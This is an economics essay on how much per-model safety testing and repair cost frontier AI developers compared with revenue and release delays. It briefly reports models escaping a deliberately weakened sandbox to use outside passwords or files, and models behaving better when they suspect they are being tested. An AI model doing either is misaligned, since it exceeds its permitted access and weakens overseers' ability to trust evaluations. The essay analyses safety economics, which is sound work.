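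Testing models on publicly known flaws is a cheaper substitute. OpenAI needed no exploit broker to test GPT-6.2 Astra on public browser flaws, but such tests need newer flaws as models learn about the old ones. Anthropic counts how many of 1,829 public vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With Mythos 5.2 already near 90%, the test has little room left to distinguish it from the next model.

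Other tests are already too easy to measure what new models can do. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of Anthropic's cyber tests in February 2026, two months after Opus 4.5. Anthropic's tests could also no longer rule out the next risk level for the ability to do AI research without human help, so the company relied in part on a survey of its own staff. Using a survey lets a developer put off paying for a new test, but the developer then knows less about the model.

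Tests also become less useful when models recognise them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced the suspicion that they were being tested than recent earlier Claude models did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It supplements the tests with monitoring during training, reviews of how its staff used the models, and research into the models' internal workings. Some of that work is ongoing, but Anthropic has to repeat the reviews for each model.

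New abilities bring other costs besides new tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to customers above its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and more checks on the model's alignment. The next model at the same level can start with those measures in place. Anthropic instead avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which allowed it to sell the model with filters that trigger 85% less often than Fable's.

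Anthropic also chose to add to its testing in the autumn. Dianne Penn, who leads its research product management, said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went through longer testing, with more methods and some new ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic can reuse the new methods on later models, but the longer testing recurs only if the company chooses it again.

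### Repairs are hard to budget for

A developer can estimate the cost of running a test from the number of questions and the price per answer, but it can't know the results beforehand. One example is the weaker jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI only partly fixed.

Safe behaviour does not pass automatically from one model to its successor. Each new round of training can undo some of it, and the developer finds out only by testing. On Anthropic's standard tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. With its production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model in the comparison.

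The methods do carry over, and they may improve. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and set them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. The share of tasks in which the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox fell steeply from one model to the next:

| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
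| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If Anthropic found a training method that works, it can apply the method to the next model for much less than it cost to discover, so repairs of this kind should get cheaper. But recent models are also quicker to suspect that they are being tested, so part of the improvement could be that they behave better when they think they are being watched.

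Safeguards outside the model need the least repeating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* distinguishes safety training in the model, which covers harmful tasks and prompt injection, from measures in the product, such as running the agent in a sandbox and controlling its internet access. OpenAI has to train each new model to refuse harmful tasks, but it can reuse the sandbox after checking that it still contains the new model.

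Misuse filters fall between the two. Anthropic designed the filters on Fable 5.1 to block the same cyber requests as those on Fable 5, but widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable, so the filters also blocked some harmless work. Ten weeks later, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Not all of the work on filters should be counted as a safety cost, because customers whose legitimate requests go through are more likely to keep paying.

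Developers can also have to repair a model after release, when it is already earning. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what they could do, and lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that block more cyber tasks. In a prospectus passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors that it may discover some abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Spending less on tests before release may therefore raise the cost of repairs afterwards.

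### Outside testers and paperwork

The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outside testers can reuse their methods from one model to the next, but for each model they need new access and must run the tests and write the reports again. More money would not always speed up this work, because several groups often share one connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on each group's use, and they can reach the cap before they have spent their budgets.

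Developers can gain time by giving testers an early version of a model. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The difference probably made METR's findings on that ability err towards caution. An early version weaker than the final one would lead testers to underestimate the risk.

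Much of the text in a system card stays the same from one model to the next. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the summary of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2, and he skipped the introduction to the Opus 5 card because it was the same as before. The work is in the results, which staff have to collect, check and interpret again for each card.

### A trial that outlasted its models

Some questions about a model take months to answer whatever the budget. One is whether a chatbot can help someone with no laboratory training do the kind of work that making a virus requires. Written tests can measure what the model knows, but not whether a beginner could make progress in a laboratory with its help.

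Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the misuse filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

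Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five in the internet group, which had no chatbots (6.6%), finished the three core tasks. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. They had expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

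The available models changed while the laboratory sessions were still running. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 five weeks before the first session and replaced it with Opus 4.1 seventeen days before the last. Participants could use GPT-5 from 7 August, for the final 12 of the 39 sessions, and Opus 4.1 only for the final five. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The trial took 237 days from first session to publication, more than three times the 75 days Opus 4 was the newest Opus model.

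With more money, extra staff might have shortened the six months between the last session and publication, and longer working days might have saved a few weeks in the laboratory. But cells take days to grow back each time someone divides them, and participants had to do this three times in a row to pass that task. They also needed time to fail and try again. Paying for more participants would have made the result more precise but would not have produced it any sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer.

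If a developer had to run such a trial on every finished model, it would have to delay each release by at least the eight weeks of laboratory work. The Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 were the newest in their line for an average of 74 days, so the delay would be about three-quarters as long. It would probably cost the developer far more than the trial itself.

Developers use shorter exercises instead. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts work with the model on two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. On the first problem, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 on the second. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic can fit an exercise this short into a release schedule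 and repeat it for every major model. The evidence is weaker, though, because these figures are estimates of how the work would have gone without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had a second group who worked without one.

The long trial is better suited to checking the short tests than to clearing a particular model for release. Participants could switch between models freely, so the trial measured how much the models of mid-2025 together helped beginners. Its result suggests that written biology tests, on which those models had outscored experts, overstated the help a novice would get in the lab. The Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers fund, helped fund the trial. One trial of this kind can serve all of those developers, so it is a standing cost that no single model has to earn back. Its result will not hold indefinitely, though. Hong and colleagues caution that both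 the models and people's skill in using them are changing, and that their figure should not be taken as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

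## The arithmetic of cost share and delay

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish F, the amount they spend on the safety of each model. Outsiders can still test the third premise, that safety work takes a growing share of what each model earns, by working out how F, monthly revenue and commercial lifetime would have to change for it to be true.

### When a shorter life raises the cost share

A hypothetical developer spends $50 million on the safety of each model and earns $400 million a month from it. If the model sells for twelve months, it brings in $4.8 billion and the cost share is 1.0%. If it sells for four months, it brings in $1.6 billion and the share is 3.1%. The remaining rows of the table show the share when revenue or F also changes.

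| F | Revenue a month | Lifetime | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $400 million | 12 months | 1.0% |
| $50 million | $400 million | 4 months | 3.1% |
| $50 million | $800 million | 4 months | 1.6% |
| $50 million | $1.2 billion | 4 months | 1.0% |
| $100 million | $1.2 billion | 4 months | 2.1% |

If 1 marks an earlier model and 2 a later one, the cost share rises only when

F₂ / F₁ > (r₂ / r₁) × (L₂ / L₁)

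In words, the lifetime has to shrink by a larger factor than monthly revenue grows relative to F. In the fourth row, monthly revenue triples and the lifetime falls to a third, so the two changes cancel. In the last row, F also doubles, so monthly revenue grows by a factor of only 1.5 relative to F, which is too little to offset the shorter lifetime.

Counting by year gives the same answer. A developer whose models last four months releases three a year and spends $50 million on safety for each. That comes to $150 million a year, or 3.1% of its $4.8 billion yearly revenue. In general, a developer releases 12/L models a year, spends 12F/L and earns 12r, so the ratio is again F / (r × L).

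The yearly count also avoids the easy mistake of using the whole company's revenue for r, which is the revenue of one model. Developers usually sell several models at once. Suppose the $400 million a month comes from two models sold side by side, each lasting four months. The developer then makes six releases a year and spends $300 million, so the cost share is 6.3%, twice what the formula gives if r is the company's total revenue. Multiplying F by the number of releases in a period and dividing by the company's revenue for that period gives a practical estimate of the share.

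### What Anthropic earns per release

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026, so its figures are the best available for this arithmetic. Financial Express reports that its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month in that half. The table combines these figures with the average gaps Segreto found between Anthropic's releases.

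| Period | Revenue a month | Days between releases | Revenue per release | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $32 million | 116 | $123 million | 41% |
| 2025 | $383 million | 55 | $692 million | 7.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $2.7 billion | 29 | $2.6 billion | 1.9% |

From 2024 to 2026, the gap between releases fell to a quarter of its length, but monthly revenue rose 84-fold, so Anthropic earned about 21 times as much per release. For the cost share to have risen, F would have had to grow more than 21-fold. SwiftAlerts' count, which leaves out minor releases, gives about half as many releases for 2026 and so about twice the revenue per release.

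F may have grown quickly too. Revenue per release grew at a rate of nearly six times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running benchmarks on the best model of the day rose by three to eighteen times a year. At the upper end of that range, the cost of running tests would have outgrown Anthropic's revenue. But that cost started small and is only one part of F. Much of the rest is pay for staff and outside experts, which does not multiply several times in a year.

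Developers might instead let safety spending grow with their research budget. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Suppose Anthropic had spent an amount equal to 5% of those estimates on safety work for new models in both periods. The bill would have risen from $60 million to $297 million, but its share of revenue would have fallen from 5.2% to 1.8%. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's training costs for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, nearly nine-tenths of that year's revenue.

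So premise 3 was false for Anthropic over these two years unless F grew enormously. Whether it stays false depends on growth, which is slowing. Revenue rose 47%, from $11,555 million in the second quarter to $16,956 million in the third, after rising 144% the quarter before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By the end of October, the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If revenue kept growing at that pace for a year, it would multiply nearly five times. If the number of releases also doubled that year, F could still multiply by about 2.4 before the cost share rose. If revenue and releases both only doubled each year, any increase in F would raise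 the share.

OpenAI is closer to that point. According to Sevilla and colleagues, its monthly revenue slightly more than doubled between July 2025 and February 2026, while its average gap between releases shrank by a third. On those rough figures, revenue per release grew by only about 40%, so F would have taken a larger share if it grew by more than that.

### How large F would have to be

The cost share could be falling and still be large. The next table shows how large F would have to be to reach 1%, 5% and 10% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. One column assumes a single model that sells for the whole six months, and another assumes six releases in that time, which is roughly Segreto's pace. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a developer with a hundredth of that revenue, $27 million a month, which is slightly less than Anthropic made in 2024.

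| Cost share | Anthropic, one model | Anthropic, six releases | Small developer, one model | Small developer, six releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $163 million | $27 million each | $1.6 million | $270,000 each |
| 5% | $814 million | $136 million each | $8.1 million | $1.4 million each |
| 10% | $1.63 billion | $271 million each | $16.3 million | $2.7 million each |

Even 5% would be a large sum for Anthropic to spend on checking and repairing new models, about a seventh of its estimated computing bill for training, research and internal use in the same six months.

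A generous guess at the real F is much lower. Repeating a hacking test sixty times on a frontier model might cost up to $900,000 at late-2026 prices, and ten tests at that price would cost $9 million. A hundred staff each spending two months on the release, at an assumed $1 million a year per person, would bring the total to about $26 million. Six such releases would cost $156 million, just under 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. This guess leaves out repairs, whose cost outsiders can't estimate, but the real share could be several times higher and still be below 5%.

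The dollar figure may understate the cost. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for serving customers, training models and research, and its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for every dollar. If testers use computing power that would otherwise have served customers, each dollar of it could cost $6.80 in lost sales. At that rate, the $9 million of tests in the guess would cost about $62 million, F would rise to $79 million, and six releases would take 2.9% of revenue instead of 1%.

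That is an upper limit, because a company can also take computing power for tests from research, or rent more, rather than take it from customers. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above its long-term rates, and Rijo reports that the company attributes much of its operating loss to this spending. When a company rents more, the extra cost of a test is the higher rent, which is much less than the sales the same machines could earn.

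Anthropic may give up more revenue by enforcing its usage rules than through anything in F. According to The Indian Express, it estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so these customers accounted for about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of them were dangerous, and Anthropic says it keeps earning from them while it investigates. But the revenue lost to enforcement rises and falls with sales, so it is about the same share of revenue whether a model sells for four months or twelve.

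### What a month's wait costs

How much a developer loses by waiting depends mostly on what customers do in the meantime.

Suppose rivals determine the date on which a model becomes obsolete, and the developer has nothing to sell until it releases the model. If the model would earn $400 million a month, a one-month delay costs $400 million however long the model would have sold. That is a twelfth (8.3%) of the total revenue for a model that would have sold for twelve months, and a quarter for one that would have sold for four. In both cases, the delay costs eight times as much as the $50 million of safety work.

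The loss is larger still if a model earns most when it is new. Suppose a model with a four-month life would earn $700 million in its first month, then $500 million, $250 million and $150 million as rivals improve. The total is again $1.6 billion. If the model comes out a month late and rivals have kept improving in the meantime, the developer loses the first month's $700 million, which is 44% of the total.

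In practice the old model usually stays on sale until the new one replaces it, so a delay costs the developer only the difference in revenue between them. If the old model still earns $300 million a month and the new one would earn $400 million, a month's delay costs $100 million. That is 2.1% of the new model's revenue if it sells for twelve months and 6.3% if it sells for four. It is only twice F. If the old model earned more than $350 million a month, the safety work would cost more than the month's delay.

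| One month's delay | Loss | Share of 12-month revenue | Share of 4-month revenue | Loss divided by F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to sell | $400 million | 8.3% | 25% | 8 |
| Old model earns $300 million a month | $100 million | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2 |

Shorter lifetimes also mean more delays each year. A developer that delays each of its three yearly releases by a month loses three times as much a year as one that delays a single release by a month. But it also pays F three times, so the ratio of delay losses to F stays the same.

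A developer that loses sales loses less profit than revenue, because it also spends less on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. Some marketing costs continue during a delay, so the profit lost per dollar of sales lies between these figures. Losing $100 million in sales would therefore cost Anthropic between $66 million and $85 million in profit, which is $16 million to $35 million more than the $50 million of safety work.

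Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers mostly keep buying a developer's models even when rivals have better ones. Mowshowitz partly attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he writes, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Even so, revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, whereas it would have fallen if Anthropic's old models had become worthless as soon as a rival overtook them.

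A new model can also bring in less money per task than the old one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, equal to about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Anthropic may have needed those price cuts to keep customers, but some customers would have paid the old price for another month if the new version had been late.

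Anthropic's month-to-month growth gives an upper limit on what a month's delay would cost it. Its run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion during October, or about $830 million a month. If the whole company had been a month behind schedule, it would have earned roughly that much less in the month. New models can account for only part of the rise, because existing customers also use Claude more over time and Anthropic keeps adding computing power. But even if new models accounted for just a tenth, a month's delay would cost $83 million, about three times the $26 million guess for F.

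Testing delays a release only by the time it takes after everything else is ready, because testers can work on early versions while engineers prepare the launch. Extra money can shorten that delay. Suppose a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue of $2.7 billion a month. Each day of delay would then cost about $9 million, and it would make sense to pay for more staff and machines to save even one day. A large developer can therefore spend freely on tests while giving testers very little time. But money cannot do much to shorten a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, and at the same rate an eight-week wait for one would cost Anthropic about $500 million.

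Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. It hasn't said what this delay cost, and it may make up some of the lost time before the model's release. Because the delay was for security rather than testing, it is weak evidence of how long Anthropic would wait for test results. The company also warns that AI systems that help build their successors could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

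### Large and small developers

If F is the same for everyone and the cost of waiting grows with revenue, the expense should matter most to small developers and the delay to large ones. We can see how far this holds by comparing Anthropic with the developer a hundred times smaller under the same assumptions. Both spend $26 million on the safety of each model and release a model a month, and each new model adds 10% to monthly revenue.

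| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Developer 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue a month | $2.7 billion | $27 million |
| Safety cost per model | $26 million | $26 million |
| Safety cost as a share of revenue | 1% | 96% |
| Cost of a month's delay | $271 million | $2.7 million |
| Delay cost as a share of a month's revenue | 10% | 10% |
| Delay cost divided by safety cost | about 10 | about 0.1 |

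For Anthropic a month's wait costs ten times as much as the safety work, and for the small developer a tenth as much. The two costs are equal when

r = F / (u × d)

where u is the share that the new model adds to monthly revenue and d is the delay in months. With these numbers that happens at $260 million a month. Anthropic earned about $190 million a month in the first half of 2025 and $460 million in the third quarter, so it would have crossed the line during that year.

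The inference about money is stronger than the one about time. The safety cost takes almost all of the small developer's revenue and 1% of Anthropic's, while delay costs each of them 10% of a month's revenue. Delay is the larger of Anthropic's two costs, but it doesn't hurt Anthropic more than it hurts the small developer. If anything, the small developer could lose a bigger share of its sales, because a company with few established customers may depend on each new model to attract them.

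The 10% figure will also differ between large developers. A late model may cost OpenAI little revenue at first, because ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee. The Indian Express reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Some have agreed to minimum spending, but others can cut back as soon as a rival offers something better. Anthropic probably has more to lose from a month's delay than a company of the same size that relies on subscriptions.

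F is unlikely to be the same for everyone, either. Tests on a small, cheap model cost far less, and a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier may not need the expensive new tests. If its F were $270,000, its cost share would be 1%, the same as Anthropic's. A small developer bears the full burden when its model is as capable as the leaders', because it needs the same tests and experts but has a hundredth of the revenue to pay for them.

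Whether such a developer can afford the work depends more on its investors than on its sales. In 2024, Anthropic had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, so it spent nearly nine times its revenue. If it had paid the same $26 million for each of three releases that year, the total of $78 million would have been 20% of its revenue but only 2.3% of its spending, most of which investors covered. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). F itself is a serious obstacle only for developers with a frontier model, low sales and no investors willing to cover the difference.

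## Would a firm respond by doing less safety work?

On a generous guess, per-model safety work costs Anthropic about 1% of its revenue. The same work could cost a developer with a hundredth of the revenue almost everything it earns. Whether a developer would do less of the work if that share rose depends on what it gains from the work and what it loses by leaving it out, which these figures don't measure.

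### Required and optional work

A company that must pay a cost whatever it does has no reason to let that cost affect its other decisions. Suppose a developer must spend $30 million on safety for every model it releases, and is considering another $10 million of red-teaming. If the red-teaming would prevent $15 million of losses, the developer gains $5 million by doing it. It gains the same $5 million whether the required $30 million is 1% of what the model earns or 10%, so we can't infer from a higher cost share alone how much optional safety work the developer will do.

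The required cost does affect the decision to release. A developer won't sell a model that earns less than the safety work costs, but Anthropic is far from that point. The required cost also matters to a company that can't raise money, because spending the $30 million could leave it without the cash for red-teaming that would be worth doing.

Much safety work is optional, though. Developers largely write their own safety policies, and they decide how many versions of a model to test, how long red-teamers work and how many weaknesses to repair. Most of this work pays off while the model is on sale. If the red-teaming prevents $1.25 million of losses in each month of sales, it is worth $15 million for a model that sells for twelve months and $5 million for one that sells for four. The developer would pay $10 million for it in the first case and refuse in the second. In general, optional work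 is worth doing when

b × L ≥ c

where b is what the work is worth to the developer each month, L is the commercial lifetime and c is the cost of the work. The cost share does not appear in this rule. A developer may still cut back when lifetimes shrink, but it does so because the work has less time to pay off.

The same is true of optional work that takes time. A week's delay costs about the same in lost sales however long the model then stays on the market, but the extra testing brings less benefit if that time is short.

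### Spreading the cost over sales

Economists have studied a similar incentive in ordinary research. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) argues that large firms have an advantage in research because they can spread the cost of a discovery over more output. Many earlier studies had found that, within an industry, larger firms do more research but get less out of each dollar they spend on it, and economists widely took this to mean that size is no advantage.

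Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a carmaker that could invent a way to save $1 on each car. The invention is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Suppose there are three such inventions, costing $5,000, $200,000 and $800,000. The small firm pays only for the cheapest. The large firm pays for all three, spending about $1 million to save $3 million. Its research looks less productive, because it spends $335,000 for each dollar saved per car while the small firm spends $5,000, but it makes far more money from that research.

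Likewise, fixing a safety weakness makes each of the model's later answers a little less likely to cause harm, so the fix is worth more the more answers the developer sells before a successor takes over. If the model's lifetime falls by two-thirds and monthly sales stay the same, the developer sells two-thirds fewer answers and should make fewer fixes, leaving out those that cost the most for the harm they prevent.

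But Anthropic's monthly sales grew so fast between 2024 and early 2026 that each release earned far more, even though releases came much closer together. Cost spreading therefore predicts that Anthropic would do more optional safety work on each model in those years. The theory supports premise 4 only for a developer whose models' lives shrink faster than its monthly sales grow.

In *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987) used US Federal Trade Commission data on business units, the divisions of a company that each sell one line of products. Among units that did research, larger ones spent no greater share of their sales on it, but size did affect whether a unit did any research. If safety work follows the same pattern, developers would spend a similar share of revenue on models that sell a lot and models that sell moderately, and might do no optional safety work on those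 that sell very little. These findings are about the size of businesses, so applying them to the lifetime of a product is an inference.

The theory also suggests that shorter model lifetimes would push developers away from safety work on a single model and towards methods they can reuse. *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) compares research on new products with research on better ways of making existing ones. A firm can't easily sell a better manufacturing process by itself, and the process does less to help the firm grow, so its value depends more on how much the firm already produces. Red-teaming a single model is similar, because the results are of little use to anyone not selling that model. A training method that also works on later models keeps its value when the first model is replaced.

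A developer with a successful model on sale has less to gain than a newcomer from hurrying out its next one, which gives it more time to test. Clancy and Dyèvre describe this kind of incentive as the "replacement effect", an idea that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A firm already selling a product gains less from a better version because the new version takes sales from the old one. This holds only while the firm's customers stay. If a rival's model would take them, the established developer has more to lose than a newcomer.

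### Losses that outlast the model

An accident can cost the developer more than the sales of the model that caused it, because customers may stop trusting its other models or a government may order it to stop selling all of them. The benefit of safety work can therefore continue after the model stops selling, which the analysis so far has not counted.

Suppose a $5 million test lowers the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points for each month the model is on sale, and an accident would stop all the developer's sales for a month. The table shows the expected sales the test would save for developers of three sizes. The largest developer has Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026.

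| Developer's monthly sales | Saved over 12 months | Saved over 4 months | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion | $32.4 million | $10.8 million | Yes, for both lifetimes |
| $600 million | $7.2 million | $2.4 million | Only for 12 months |
| $27 million | $0.3 million | $0.1 million | No, for either |

The shorter life cuts the benefit to a third in every row, but it changes only the middle developer's decision. The largest developer still runs the test because it has so much to lose. The smallest would not run the test with either lifetime unless it had a reason other than lost sales.

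These figures assume that the risk builds up steadily while the model is on sale. If attackers find the worst weaknesses in the first week, a model sold for four months is nearly as dangerous as one sold for twelve, and the test is worth almost as much. The same is true of lasting harm, because someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon still knows it after the developer retires the model.

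No developer has yet been stopped from selling all its products. The nearest case is the US government's restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which covered two models and came before any accident of the kind in the table. New filters got the limits on Fable 5 lifted, so the extra safety work led directly to more sales.

Business customers may also pay for some safety work because it makes the product better. A company that lets a model read its email has good reason to want one that resists hidden instructions, and a law firm wants one that doesn't invent cases. Customers who pay by usage can switch developers if a model performs badly. But they can judge only the faults they come across. They can't easily tell whether a model would help a stranger make a virus, so their spending gives a developer much less reason to test for that.

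Legal liability can make a developer count harm to strangers as its own cost. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why this matters when a disaster would hurt everyone. In the model, two rivals race to deploy a very powerful AI system, and the payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Waiting: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of the system, S the share of it left for the rival that waits, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each rival, and I the investment needed to deploy. A developer bears the same cost of disaster whether it deploys first or waits while its rival deploys. So however large D is, deploying first pays better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × π). The cost of disaster does affect the choice if the law makes the developer that deployed pay for the harm. Tan finds that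 liability of 2D, the combined loss of the two rivals, stops them from deploying when they expect to lose by deploying.

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but in today's market several developers sell models of similar ability. If S rises from 0 to 0.4, the system has to be five times as valuable before rushing is worthwhile. Tan's claim that smaller disasters would not slow the race may also not apply to ordinary models, since a developer whose model causes a scandal can lose customers to rivals. Liability gives a developer that could be bankrupted by a moderate accident little extra reason to prevent a huge one, because a court can't collect more than the company owns.

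### A limited safety budget

The objection about required costs assumes that a developer will pay for any safety work worth more to it than it costs. Redwood Research instead considers a developer that accepts only a limited total sacrifice for safety, perhaps because a competitor is close behind or because the company's leaders care less about the risks than some of the staff do.

If a developer's safety budget is fixed, required costs reduce what it can spend on optional work. Suppose it spends $48 million a year on the safety of its new models, and each release requires $10 million of that. With one release a year, it has $38 million left for optional work. With three, it has $18 million left, or $6 million per model, which is 84% less than with one release.

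Safety should fall by less than that if the developer chooses well. In Redwood's model, the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, so it drops the least cost-effective ones first when money is short. Better techniques would provide more safety for the same money, and the budget can also grow. Redwood argues that a developer that makes faster technical progress will usually spend more on safety, because further progress becomes worth less to it. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances soon spread to other companies.

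A developer may instead do safety work to satisfy regulators, critics or its own employees, who may have different ideas about which risks matter. Redwood thinks this case is plausibly more important. The developer then has reason to keep the measures that satisfy those people and cut the ones they would not miss, even if the measures it cuts prevent more harm. For example, it might keep a familiar test in the system card and drop an unusual one that nobody outside the company knew about. Total spending would then be a poor guide to how much safety was lost.

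### What drug companies do when trials take longer

Drug companies face a version of the same problem, and economists have measured their response. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin testing a drug on people. Each year of trials therefore leaves one less year to sell the drug before the patent expires and other firms can sell cheap copies.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) describe two prostate cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*. One, on patients whose cancer had spread, took 3 years, so a patent filed on the day it began would have 17 years left. The other, on patients whose cancer had not spread, took 18 years, which would leave 2. US law can restore up to five years of the lost time. A company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

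In their model, a company pays for trials only if

effective monopoly life × yearly profit ≥ cost of the trials

Effective monopoly life is the number of years the company can expect to sell the drug without competing copies, multiplied by the chance that the trials succeed. Later years count for less because money received later is worth less and a better drug may have replaced this one by then. The rule has the same form as the one for optional safety work, with effective monopoly life in place of L.

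This is hard to test because nobody can observe the drugs that companies never developed. Budish and colleagues grouped cancers as doctors do, by organ and by how far the disease has spread. For each of 201 groups, they compared the number of trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 with the share of patients who survived five years. Survival predicts the length of a trial because a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when most of them live for years anyway.

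| Type of cancer | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant parts of the body | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Spread nearby | about 50% | about 10,000 |
| Not spread | about 70% | about 6,000 |

Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and this held after Budish and colleagues controlled for the number of patients.

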